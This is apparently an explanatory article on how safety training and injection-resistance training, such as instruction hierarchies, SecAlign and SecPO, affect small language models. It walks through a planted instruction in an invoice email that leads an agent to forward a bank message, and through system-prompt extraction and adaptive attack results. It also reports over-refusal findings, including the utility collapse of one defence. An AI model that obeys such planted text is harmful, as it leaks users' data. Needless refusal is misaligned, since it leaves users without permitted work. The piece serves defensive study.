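# Safety training in small language models and their resistance to prompt injection

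## Small language models, prompt injection and the safety-training pipeline

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. A small language model has up to about 12 billion parameters, few enough to run on a phone, a laptop or a single cheap graphics card (GPU). A cloud model runs on its developer's servers, and the developer usually keeps its size secret. Prompt injection is an attack in which text in a model's input makes the model follow an attacker's instruction. Developers often regard small models as easier to inject, and a common explanation is that their size leaves them too little capacity for the safety training that makes large ones more resistant.

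### What counts as small

No standard definition separates small language models from large ones. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper from Nvidia, defines a small model as one that fits on a common consumer device and answers fast enough to serve one user. In 2025, that included most models below 10 billion parameters.

A model with three billion parameters takes up 6 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. Quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits, reduces this to 1.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, leaving room on a phone for other things that the 16-bit version would mostly crowd out. Google's estimates, which add 20% for overhead, put its 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model at 26.7 gigabytes in 16-bit form and 6.7 in 4-bit form. The text that the model is working on needs memory too. UVA Research Computing's *Gemma 3 Memory Requirements* gives 2.4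 gigabytes for the weights of the older 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 at 4 bits, plus 0.4 for a context of 4,000 tokens or 11.6 for one of 128,000. An agent that reads long web pages can therefore run out of memory on a device that holds its weights comfortably.

A model with more parameters can take up less memory than one with fewer. PrismML's *Introducing Ternary Bonsai 2.5 27B* describes a 27-billion-parameter model that takes up 5.9 gigabytes, less than the 4-bit Gemma 4 12B. Meta's Muse Glimmer has 30 billion parameters, but The Indian Express' *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026) calls it a small language model because it runs on one consumer GPU. Both models exceed the 12-billion-parameter limit. If an explanation depends on capacity, size has to be measured in parameters, not by what a vendor calls small.

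Most of the small models that developers and researchers use come from several families. Google's Gemma 4 comes in two sizes for phones, E2B and E4B, and a 12B size for consumer GPUs and workstations. The "E" stands for "effective", and because of their large lookup tables, the E models need much more memory than the label suggests. Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama 3.2, Microsoft's Phi and OpenBMB's MiniCPM all include models of 4 billion parameters or fewer. Newer models include Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-2.6B*. Qwen is probably the most widely used family. Business Standard's *Alibaba's Qwen AI models cross 3 billion downloads, overtake Meta, Google* (2026) reports Alibaba's figure of more than 3 billion downloads in six months, though that counts Qwen models of every size.

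Many of these models are used in agents, which are programs that let a language model call tools, such as functions that search the web, read a file or send a message. The Nvidia paper argues that most of an agent's work is narrow and repetitive, so a generalist model is wasted on it. It estimates that serving a 7-billion-parameter model is 10 to 30 times cheaper than serving one with 70 to 175 billion parameters. A small model can also work offline, keep private data on the device and learn a strict output format in a few GPU-hours of fine-tuning. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, recommends using small models by default and large ones as a fallback for hard cases, including safety-critical judgment. This division creates a security problem because summarising an email looks easy and so goes to the small model, but nothing about the task reveals in advance that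 the email contains an attack.

### Injection and jailbreaks

An email assistant on a laptop might have two tools, one that reads the inbox and one that sends mail. In the system prompt, the standing instructions at the top of the model's input, the developer has told the model to send only what the owner asks it to send. When the owner asks for a summary of today's mail, the program fetches the messages and pastes them below the request. One message looks like an invoice, but its last line is an instruction to forward the latest message from the bank to the invoice's sender before summarising anything. The model receives the system prompt, the request and the invoice as one sequence of tokens. If the model responds with a call to the sending tool that follows this instruction, the program carries out the call, and the attacker gets the bank's message without touching the laptop.

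This is indirect injection, because the instruction arrived in material the agent fetched. In direct injection, the user types the overriding instruction, for instance by telling the assistant to ignore its developer's rules and print its system prompt. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) attributes both forms to combining trusted and untrusted content in one input. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection*, a security guide for a personal agent that connects language models to messaging and tools, warns that even when only the owner can message the bot, any web page, attachment or pasted log can carry instructions.

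A jailbreak, by contrast, is a prompt that a user writes to get a model to produce content it was trained to refuse, such as directions for making a weapon. People confuse the two terms often enough that the programmer Simon Willison (2024) wrote a post to distinguish them. *SoK* (2026), which classifies injection attacks, defines a jailbreak by its goal and target, and an injection by its mechanism, which is to override an instruction that has more authority. Some attacks are both. But getting a support bot to recommend a competitor is only an injection, because it breaks only the operator's rules, and a role-play trick on a model with no system prompt is only a jailbreak, because there is no instruction to override.

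*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) treats safety training as an approximation of the set of objectives that an agent may pursue. A jailbreak is a request for something outside that set, while a direct injection can be a request for something inside it that conflicts with a higher-priority instruction, so an agent that resists every jailbreak may still fall to injection. The same reasoning applies to the invoice, because forwarding an email is harmless in itself and owners ask for it every day. A model that has learned to refuse harmful requests would have no reason to refuse this one unless it considered where the instruction came from. Most evaluations of safety training don't test for that. According to *Prompt Injection as an Emerging Threat* (2025), they mainly check whether outputs are safe or toxic, not whether the model keeps to its task when it meets adversarial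 instructions.

### How safety training works

Developers first pretrain a model on a large body of text, which teaches it to continue text plausibly. They then usually apply supervised fine-tuning, followed by training on preference data. *SPIRIT* (2025) gives this order in its summary of safety alignment. Red-teaming finds remaining failures and supplies data for further training.

In supervised fine-tuning the model learns to imitate example answers. The training set $D$ holds pairs of an input $x$ and a good answer $y$, and training lowers the loss

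$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $T$ for the number of tokens in the answer, $y_t$ for the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before it. The term $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability the model gives to the correct next token, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the training set. A token adds about 0.1 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if the model gave it 0.01. For safety training, the pairs include harmful requests answered with refusals.

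Imitation has a limit: someone has to write the good answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Ouyang and colleagues applied to instruction-following in 2022, needs only comparisons. People look at two answers to the same input and pick the better one, $y_w$, over the worse one, $y_l$. A second network, the reward model $r_\phi$ with parameters $\phi$, learns to give the preferred answer the higher score:

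$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

The function $\sigma$ squeezes the difference between the two scores into a probability between 0 and 1. The language model then generates answers of its own, and training raises

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

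The first term is the average score of the model's own answers to inputs from $D$, which at this stage is a set of prompts. The second penalizes the model for moving away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy saved after supervised fine-tuning. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the two models' probabilities differ, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that difference is penalized. If the new model is ten times as likely as the frozen copy to give some answer, the penalty for that answer is about $2.3\beta$. The penalty is needed because the reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgment, and a language model trained only to maximize its score can produce text that scores well but reads badly. Direct preference optimization, a common alternative, trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

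In all of these formulas, $x$ is a single block containing the system prompt, the owner's request and the invoice, and nothing in the mathematics marks one as having more authority than another. Any resistance to injection that a model acquires has to come from the data, through examples in which the input contains a planted instruction and the good answer ignores it. Some developers train on such examples deliberately. The number of parameters doesn't appear in the formulas either, so size can matter only indirectly, through how well one set of weights can fit many kinds of example at once and through the alignment tax, the general ability that a model may lose in alignment training.

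Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a model to find failures. To turn a failure into training data, a developer pairs the prompt that worked with the answer the model should have given, trains on the pair, and attacks again. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes a small version of this process for jailbreaks. Its training data consist of 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, each paired with a jailbroken rewording. The model refuses the plain request by default, and training pushes it to give the same refusal to the reworded one. A separate sample of 100 requests serves as the test, since a model could memorise the attacks it trained on. The same method could plausibly be used for injection by training the model to give the same summary of the invoice with and without the planted line.

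### Attack success rate and utility

Researchers measure resistance by the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{N_{\text{success}}}{N_{\text{total}}}$$

Utility is the share of the user's legitimate tasks that the system completes, with or without an attack present. Suppose two assistants each process 100 emails with planted instructions. The first obeys the attacker 5 times and writes 90 usable summaries, while the second never obeys the attacker but writes only 10. Attack success rate alone would rank the second higher, even though it fails to produce a usable summary for 90 of the emails. Utility alone can miss successful attacks, because an assistant can write a perfect summary and also forward the bank's message.

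A small model can appear to resist an attack because it cannot understand it. In *Behind the Tip of Efficiency*, Yi, Cong and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models with under 4 billion parameters and three with 7 or 8 billion against jailbreaks. TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion, gave harmful answers to 63.8% of plainly worded harmful questions, the highest rate of any model tested. Against ArtPrompt, an attack that hides the forbidden word in a picture made of text characters, its rate was 8.9%, about half the 18.0% of the much larger Llama 3 8B. Yi and colleagues concluded that TinyLlama could not decode the attack, because its responses often contained meaningless phrases unrelated to the prompt. An agent that cannot produce a valid tool call would similarly appear secure against prompt injection.

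The rate also depends on what counts as success, so rates from studies with different rules are not comparable. Yi and colleagues replaced keyword rules, which had counted irrelevant output as successful attacks, with a separate classifier model. OpenClaw cites a public contest with 272,000 attacks on agents, which counted an attack as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user. Under that rule, the forwarded bank message would not count if the summary mentioned it.

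### The explanation under test

Yi and colleagues state the core of the capacity explanation in a sentence: because of their limited parameter size, small models usually put helpfulness before harmlessness, which leaves too little emphasis on safety alignment. OpenClaw gives the practitioner's version, that smaller and cheaper models are more open to hijacking and that anyone who must use one should restrict its tools. Put together, the explanation makes three claims, each of which could be true or false without the others:

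1. Limited capacity leaves a small model less room for safety training.
2. Less safety training makes a model less resistant to injected instructions.
3. Developers therefore compensate outside the weights, with system prompts and with checks around tool calls.

Data from Yi and colleagues weaken the claim about capacity. They find that security tends to fall as models shrink, but conclude that parameter count is not the primary factor under direct attack. Llama 3.2 1B answered only 2.0% of the plainly worded harmful questions, while TinyLlama, which is nearly the same size, answered 63.8%. Under jailbreaks, the larger models in some families are more vulnerable. The average success rate rises from 34.3% for the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to 50.4% for the 3-billion one, and from 7.4% for Llama 3.2 1B to 23.5% for the 3B version. Some of that rise may occur because the larger models understand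 complicated attacks better. The cleanest comparison holds size constant. Llama 3 8B answered 5.9% of the harmful questions, while a version further trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, answered 47.4%, a difference that must come from the training.

All of this concerns jailbreaks, so it bears on prompt injection only if the claim about safety training holds, and that claim is ambiguous about which kind of training it means. Training a model to refuse harmful content would not stop the injection in the invoice example. Training it to disregard instructions in fetched text might, but a developer can do plenty of one kind of training and none of the other.

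Android Developers' *Mitigate prompt injection attacks* advises app makers to add protections outside the model's weights: clear system prompts, delimiters around untrusted text, minimal permissions and user confirmation before any risky action. It does not limit this advice to small models. OpenClaw likewise advises keeping sandboxes and approval rules in place around the strongest models it recommends, so the presence of these measures is weak evidence that a developer distrusts a model because of its size.

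OpenClaw's phrase "smaller/cheaper" also treats size and price as the same property. In the contest it cites, attacks succeeded more often against Anthropic's cheaper models, with rates of 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% for Haiku 4.5. Anthropic does not disclose these models' parameter counts. Haiku may be far larger than any model that runs on a laptop, and its price reflects commercial decisions as well as size. Attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro, then a Google flagship, which is more than six times the rate for Haiku. Results for cheap cloud models can show how much resistance a developer has trained into an inexpensive product, but they cannot establish how much a model with 3 billion parameters can learn.

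## How cloud models are trained to resist injected instructions

Ordinary safety training gives a model little protection against injection. *SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) tested planted instructions in the inputs of Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama 3 8B Instruct, two open models whose developers had already aligned them. Simple hand-written attacks succeeded more than half the time, and the strongest automated ones succeeded 89% and 97% of the time. The two models were not noticeably more secure than versions the researchers had fine-tuned on plain example answers.

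### Training an order of authority

The best-known method comes from OpenAI's *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), which compared existing models to a computer on which every program runs with full privileges. The paper proposed ranking the developer's system message above the user's message, and the user's message above anything a tool returns. A lower-ranked instruction is "aligned" if it fits the higher-ranked ones, as when a user asks a car-sales bot to speak Spanish, and "misaligned" if it contradicts them or is unrelated to them. The model should follow aligned instructions and ignore misaligned ones, refusing only when it cannot proceed otherwise.

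To make aligned examples, a language model writes a request with several parts, such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish", and splits it into pieces, which are placed at different ranks. The target answer is the one the model would give if the whole request were in the system message. For misaligned examples, the target is the answer the model would give if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction.

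Producing that second kind of target takes several steps when the task is to process a text. Wallace and colleagues had a language model write injections for tasks such as summarising. They then collected answers from a model with an extra system message, which told it to treat any instructions in the text as data. They discarded the examples in which GPT-4 judged that the injection had still worked, and trained on the rest without the extra message, so that the model would learn to treat such instructions as data without being told to.

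For indirect injection, Wallace and colleagues started with existing examples of a model browsing the web. They used reinforcement learning to train a second model to insert instructions into the search results, rewarding it for confusing the first. They trained the first model to give its original answer, as if the inserted text were not there. In the invoice example from the previous section, that would be an ordinary summary of the day's mail. They counted every instruction in a web page or tool result as misaligned, so the model never had to decide which ones to trust.

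A model could do well on misaligned examples by ignoring every lower-ranked instruction, which would make it useless. The aligned examples discourage this. For attacks that try to extract the system prompt, the data include both requests to repeat the prompt, which the model should refuse, and harmless questions, such as whether it has a browser, which it should answer.

Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow this hierarchy, using supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, and compared it with a version trained only on data for general capabilities. Robustness improved by up to 63% on their main tests and by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of the training data, including injections through tools other than the browser. Only explaining the hierarchy in a system message helped much less. The trained model followed harmless instructions almost as well as the comparison model, except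 on two test sets designed to resemble attacks. Resistance to jailbreaks also rose by over 30%, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. Training on the hierarchy seems to help models refuse harmful requests more than refusal training helps them resist injection.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, a later OpenAI paper, write the hierarchy as a rule that narrows down the acceptable responses. It takes the roles in order, from the system message through the developer and the user to tools. Let $R$ be the set of responses that are still acceptable before a given role, which at the start means every possible response. Let $S$ be the set that satisfies that role's instructions:

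$$R_{\text{next}} = \begin{cases} R \cap S & \text{if some response lies in both sets} \\ R & \text{if none does} \end{cases}$$

The developer's rule forbids the email assistant from sending anything the owner didn't ask for, and the owner's request requires a summary. No response that meets both conditions forwards the bank's message, so the instruction in the invoice has no effect. Without the developer's rule, the formula would allow a response that both summarised the mail and forwarded the message. The stricter 2024 policy on tool results covers that case.

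Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini, a cheaper tier of GPT-5, with reinforcement learning. Each task begins with a simple high-ranked instruction, such as never to reveal a PIN, and a short Python program that checks whether a response obeyed it. An attacker model without safety guardrails writes a conflicting lower-ranked message, tries it on the current version of GPT-5-Mini, and revises it within a fixed number of attempts. GPT-5-Mini then answers the final message several times, and training reinforces the answers that pass the check. Because a program is harder to exploit than a language model acting as judge, GPT-5-Mini is less likely to learn to exploit the grader instead of obeying the higher-ranked instruction.

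The training raised average robustness across 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. On OpenAI's internal test of injections against agents, the score rose from 0.44 to 1.00. Scores in science and mathematics held steady, but the model's win rate in ordinary chat against o1, an older OpenAI model, fell from 71% to 66%.

One group of tasks targets over-refusal. It contains harmless requests that look forbidden, such as a request about a password that the system message says is not confidential. Refusing these requests counts as a failure. When Guo and colleagues left this group out, robustness rose from 94.1% to 95.7%, but helpfulness on safety-related conversations fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

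OpenAI doesn't disclose how many parameters GPT-5-Mini has, but the training didn't change that number. The model's score of 0.44 before the training was therefore due to what it had not yet learned, though a developer who saw only that score might have blamed the model's size.

Some evidence suggests that capacity matters for harder versions of the task. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) introduces a benchmark with many levels of authority instead of the usual few. Accuracy on this benchmark rises with size within Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 family, but the largest version, with 397 billion parameters, reaches only 34.1%, and the best model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reaches 42.7%. GPT-5.4 scores 39.4%, although OpenAI reported more than 99% for GPT-5 on tests with two levels. A lack of training on many levels could also explain part of the low scores. *Training LLMs to Enforce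 Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which proposes a five-level training recipe, reports that earlier published recipes stop at three or four levels.

### Preference training on injected inputs

OpenAI released no implementation of its 2024 method, and researchers working on open models developed their own. *StruQ* (2024) introduced structured queries. A program in front of the model puts the trusted prompt and the untrusted data into separate marked fields, and fine-tuning teaches the model to follow instructions only in the prompt field. SecAlign keeps the separate fields but changes what the model learns from each example. Its training pairs have three parts, which for the invoice would be:

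- The input $x$ has the request to summarise the email in the prompt field. The data field holds the invoice, with the instruction to forward the bank's message at the end.
- The preferred answer $y_w$ is a summary of the invoice.
- The rejected answer $y_l$ is a call to the sending tool that forwards the bank's message.

The planted instructions in the real training pairs are mild, because they come from the same public collection of general instructions as the tasks. In one pair, the question of whether dinosaurs exist is inserted into a programming task. The preferred answer is the program, and the rejected one is that dinosaurs are extinct. Because the collection already contains both answers, a script can build the whole training set by joining strings, without any human labeling.

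Training then uses direct preference optimization (DPO). For each answer $y$, it compares the model in training with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is again a frozen copy from before this stage:

$$g(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The value $g(y)$ is positive if training has made the answer more likely, and negative if it has made the answer less likely. DPO lowers the loss

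$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big)$$

The loss is lower when the value for the summary is further above the value for the forwarding call. Both values start at 0, so the loss starts at $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Suppose training leaves the summary as likely as before and makes the forwarding call $e^{20}$ times (about 500 million times) less likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, the setting Chen and colleagues used, the loss falls to about 0.13.

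StruQ's loss is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on $y_w$, which rewards the summary but doesn't penalize the forwarding call. Chen and colleagues argue that this is too weak, because a language model can produce so many different texts that making one more likely barely affects any other. In their tests on Llama 7B, StruQ lowered the average log probability of the rejected answers to about −140, and SecAlign to about −300. After StruQ training, the strongest attacks succeeded 27% of the time against Mistral-7B-Instruct and 45% against Llama 3 8B Instruct. When the models were trained with SecAlign instead, those rates were 1% and 8%, with no loss of general usefulness. SecAlign trained fewer than 0.5% as many weights as the models contain, which suggests that learning to resist injections takes little of a 7- or 8-billion-parameter model's capacity.

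### The same recipe at several sizes

SecAlign can make a model ignore its user's requests when it works as an agent. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov et al., 2025) applied SecAlign to Llama 3.3 70B and tested the result on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a model completes tasks by calling tools and some tool results contain attacks. Attack success fell from 14.7% to 0%, but utility fell from 59.8% to 6.2%. In SecAlign's training data the planted instruction always came last, so the model had learned to ignore the last instruction it saw. In an agent, the last instruction is often the user's request, and the model responded to it with an empty message.

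Meta-SecAlign puts about half of the planted instructions at the beginning of the data instead. It also takes both answers in each pair from the model's own earlier output, so that training doesn't push the model towards another model's style. With these changes, Llama 3.3 70B completed 84.5% of the AgentDojo tasks, and attacks succeeded 1.9% of the time. The model completed more tasks than it had without any defence, apparently because the training happened to stop this model from getting stuck on its tool calls.

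Chen and colleagues applied Meta-SecAlign to models with between 4 and 109 billion parameters. The table gives two comparisons, each between a smaller and a larger model under the same attack. SEP is a test with fixed attacks, while the adaptive attack uses a model's weights to search for wording that works against it. MMLU-Pro measures general knowledge and reasoning.

| Model | Attack | Attack success before | Attack success after | MMLU-Pro before | MMLU-Pro after |
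|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Fixed (SEP) | 97.3% | 5.8% | 64.6% | 63.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Fixed (SEP) | 98.9% | 6.4% | 84.8% | 83.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Adaptive | 87.0% | 20.7% | 46.5% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Adaptive | 98.1% | 47.1% | 67.7% | 67.6% |

In these tests, small models were no easier to attack than large ones after this training and lost no more of their general ability, so they did not appear to lack the capacity for it. The 4-billion-parameter model learned to resist fixed attacks as well as the 27-billion-parameter one, with about the same loss of general ability. Attacks on the 8-billion-parameter Llama succeeded less than half as often as attacks on the 70-billion-parameter version.

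The comparison between the two Llama models is imperfect because they come from different releases, and the 8B run used half the learning rate of the 70B run and a different setting for how many weights to adjust. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the 8B model lost three percentage points and the 70B model lost two. The agent results for Qwen3-4B are also weak evidence of its resistance. Attacks on AgentDojo succeeded against it only 3.4% of the time before any defence, but it completed just 43.3% of the user's tasks, so it may have been too weak an agent to carry out the attacker's tasks.

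### Adaptive attacks on trained defences

Low attack success rates on fixed tests can be very misleading. An adaptive attacker watches how the defended model responds and revises the injection until it works. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng et al., 2026) tested Meta-SecAlign against such attackers, allowing up to 800 attempts per example. Against the 8B Llama, fixed attacks succeeded on 1.8% of examples, and the best search-based attacker succeeded on 89.1%. For Qwen3.6-27B, the figures were 2.9% and 93.7%. Some of the difference comes from the number of attempts, since the fixed test makes only six. But an attacker could plausibly post 800 web pages, and the defence would offer almost no protection against that attacker at either model size.

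The SecPO paper attributes the failure to weak attacks in the training data and to the reference model in the DPO loss. The reference model has no defences and receives the same injected email as the trained model. DPO discourages the trained model from drifting away from this reference, which holds it close to the behaviour that training is supposed to remove. SecPO instead computes the reference probabilities from the clean email, replacing $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ with $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x_{\text{clean}})$ for both answers, where $x_{\text{clean}}$ is the input without the planted instruction.

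Chen and colleagues combined this loss with adversarial training, in which an attacker model searches for a strong injection for each example while the defended model is still learning. Averaged over three adaptive attacks not used in training, the attack success rate against the 8B Llama fell from 89.6% with Meta-SecAlign to 10.5%. For Qwen3.6-27B, it fell from 92.6% to 9.2%. Both models' average scores on six ability tests stayed within a percentage point of the undefended models' scores.

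Both models failed badly with one training recipe and did far better with another, and the recipe mattered much more than the difference in size. The 27B model may have been at a disadvantage because it trained on attacks generated against the 8B model. A bigger limitation is that the researchers tested only the 27B model as an agent. Adaptive attacks on AgentDojo succeeded against it 8.8% of the time, down from 78.8% with Meta-SecAlign, but it is unknown whether an 8B model trained this way would resist attacks when using tools.

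*SecOPD* (2026) achieves a similar result with a different method, giving the model finer-grained feedback on its own answers. It cuts the success rate of one adaptive attack on Qwen3.6-27B from 94.0% to 9.0%. However, *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) summarises two earlier evaluations that give reason for caution about any new defence. In one, adaptive attacks beat each of eight published injection defences more than half the time. In the other, *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), they succeeded more than 90% of the time against twelve defences.

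For small models, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that the highest attack success rate on Qwen3-4B, averaged across defences, rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, the increase was 11.5 percentage points. The paper also finds that adversarial training stays brittle when the generated attacks don't cover enough different strategies.

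Large cloud models are also vulnerable to prompt injection. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an adaptive attacker got GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to leak every secret in their prompts. GPT-5.4 and Gemini leaked everything within ten rounds, while Claude took longer. Developers who train against injection only once can expect attackers to find a way around that training.

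### The laboratories' training loop

The large laboratories repeatedly attack and retrain their models, and they have automated much of the attacking. An early difficulty was deciding when an attack had worked. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that an injection can aim at almost anything the user doesn't want, so no single grader covers every goal. By December 2025, OpenAI was using attackers trained with reinforcement learning to find and patch weaknesses in its Atlas browser's agent (*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, 2025). Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes adversarially training Gemini on automated attacks.

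OpenAI announced its current attacker, GPT-Red, in July 2026. GPT-Red sends a prompt to a target model, observes the response and tries again. It learned to do this through self-play, in which OpenAI trained the attacker and a varied group of defending models at the same time (OpenAI, quoted in The Hacker News, 2026). As the defenders improve, the attacker has to find new approaches, and the defenders then train on those. *GPT-Red* (2026) concludes that robustness improves when the attacker's search effort, the compute for self-play and the number of training environments grow together.

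OpenAI now uses GPT-Red to train its production models. In the company's own tests on its hardest benchmark for direct injection, GPT-5.6 Sol fails one-sixth as often as GPT-5.5, which was released four months earlier. The benchmark covers instructions that come directly from a user, so the result doesn't show how much safer an email assistant has become. GPT-Red has also been trained less on images and on attacks spread over several turns.

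Human testers are still useful. To test the retrained GPT-5-Mini, Guo and colleagues hired 127 remote workers and paid bounties on top of their wages, usually $510 for each combination of model and task type, shared among everyone who broke it. The workers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the retrained one, despite making more attempts per task. The retrained model had scored perfectly on OpenAI's fixed injection test, so the workers found weaknesses in how it follows the hierarchy that a fixed test of agents would not have revealed.

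Much of this is out of reach for someone developing a small open model, but mostly for reasons other than the model's size. Attack data are no longer the main obstacle. OpenAI has released the IH-Challenge tasks, and SecPO's optimised injections, which worked on a second model without any new search, are also public. Basic defensive training also takes little compute, especially for a small model. Meta-SecAlign takes less than half an hour on eight H100 GPUs for the 8B model, compared with seven hours on eight newer H200s for the 70B one.

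Training against strong attackers costs far more. SecPO's adversarial training of the 8B model took 18 hours on 16 H200s, or 288 GPU-hours. It tried 240 candidate injections for each of 19,157 examples, about 4.6 million in all, and used paid calls to Google's Gemini models to write and judge them. A university group ran this training, but Chen and colleagues consider training an attacker by reinforcement learning alongside the defender almost infeasible outside the leading laboratories. OpenAI says that GPT-Red used compute on the scale of some of its largest post-training runs. The cost depends mainly on how good the attacker has to be, and a company that gives away a 3-billion-parameter model has little commercial reason to pay it.

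A company that runs its model on its own servers can look for attacks in live traffic, train on them and replace the model for every user at once. A developer who releases weights gets no such data from copies running offline on phones, and each downloaded copy keeps its weaknesses until its owner installs a new version.

A developer who releases an open model also loses control over how its input is formatted. SecAlign's protection relies on the exact markers that separated prompt from data in training, and the SecAlign paper warns that performance may drop unpredictably with any others. A cloud service inserts such markers itself if the app passes the email in the right field. An app built around an open model may use the wrong template or paste the email into the user's message, where even a well-trained model has been taught to follow instructions.

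## What supervised fine-tuning and RLHF cost a small model

Chen and colleagues trained injection defences into models with 4 and 8 billion parameters without much loss of general ability. The capacity explanation, however, is mostly about the earlier, broader training that teaches a model to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. If that training makes a small model much less useful, the developer has a reason to do less of it.

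This cost is the alignment tax. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines it for reasoning models, which write out their steps before they answer. If $\mathcal{J}_r(\theta_0)$ is a model's score on reasoning tests before safety training and $\mathcal{J}_r(\theta)$ is its score afterwards, then

$$\text{tax} = \max\big(0,\; \mathcal{J}_r(\theta_0) - \mathcal{J}_r(\theta)\big)$$

A model whose score falls from 60 to 57 after training has an alignment tax of 3 points, and a model whose score improves has a tax of zero. Both the before and after scores depend on the choice of tests, and the after score also depends on the training data and method. A large tax in a small model is therefore weak evidence about its capacity unless a larger model has a smaller tax under the same training.

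### The 2022 measurements

The claim that RLHF harms the performance of small models more than that of large ones comes from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), by Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic. They used human comparisons of both helpfulness and harmlessness to train seven models with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters, each about four times the size of the one before. They then averaged each model's accuracy on seven tests of knowledge, common sense and text completion. The smaller models suffered "severe" alignment taxes, meaning that their accuracy fell after RLHF. The models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters improved when the prompt contained no worked examples, and did about as well as before when it did. Among models that had learned to write Python, RLHF also lowered the scores of the small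 ones and raised those of the large ones.

The experiment may have disadvantaged the small models in ways unrelated to their capacity. Bai and colleagues note that almost all the human comparisons involved answers written by 52-billion-parameter models, so the reward models were trained on little text of the kind a small model writes. They also found the small models harder to train stably, and left a 3-billion-parameter code model out of their results for that reason.

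The training also did little to protect the models' existing abilities. The weight $\beta$ on the penalty for drifting from the starting model was only 0.001, and Bai and colleagues thought even this might be unnecessary. Ouyang and colleagues, by contrast, had mixed pretraining text into their RLHF to avoid losing ability.

Each model was about four times the size of the last, so only one of the seven had between 1 and 12 billion parameters, the range of most of today's small models. The study also predates the practice of training small models on trillions of tokens and on the outputs of larger models.

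### The tax on newer models

In most measurements, newer small models lose a modest amount of general ability after safety training, and the loss doesn't closely follow model size. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EASE*, gave three small models extra training in refusing harmful requests, then retested them on general knowledge (MMLU), common sense (HellaSwag) and school mathematics (GSM8K). The table shows how many percentage points each model lost.

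| Model | MMLU | HellaSwag | GSM8K | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.6 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 2.7 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 3.0 |

The smaller Qwen model lost about half as much as the larger one. If limited capacity caused the losses, the smaller model should have lost more, though a one-point gap between two models may be noise. All three models had already gone through their developers' own alignment training, so these results don't include any losses from that first round.

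In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) found similar losses in reasoning models. They fine-tuned five models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 examples that pair harmful requests with careful reasoning about a safety policy. All five had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. In the 1.5B model, the average share of safe responses rose from 35.8% to 90.3%, while the average reasoning score fell from 44.2 to 43.0. The 7B model's reasoning score fell from 60.4 to 57.4, and the 8B model's from 56.3 to 55.2. The average loss across all five models was 1.1%, so the 14B and 32B models must have lost less on average than these three. Greater size seems to have reduced the loss, but only by a point or two.

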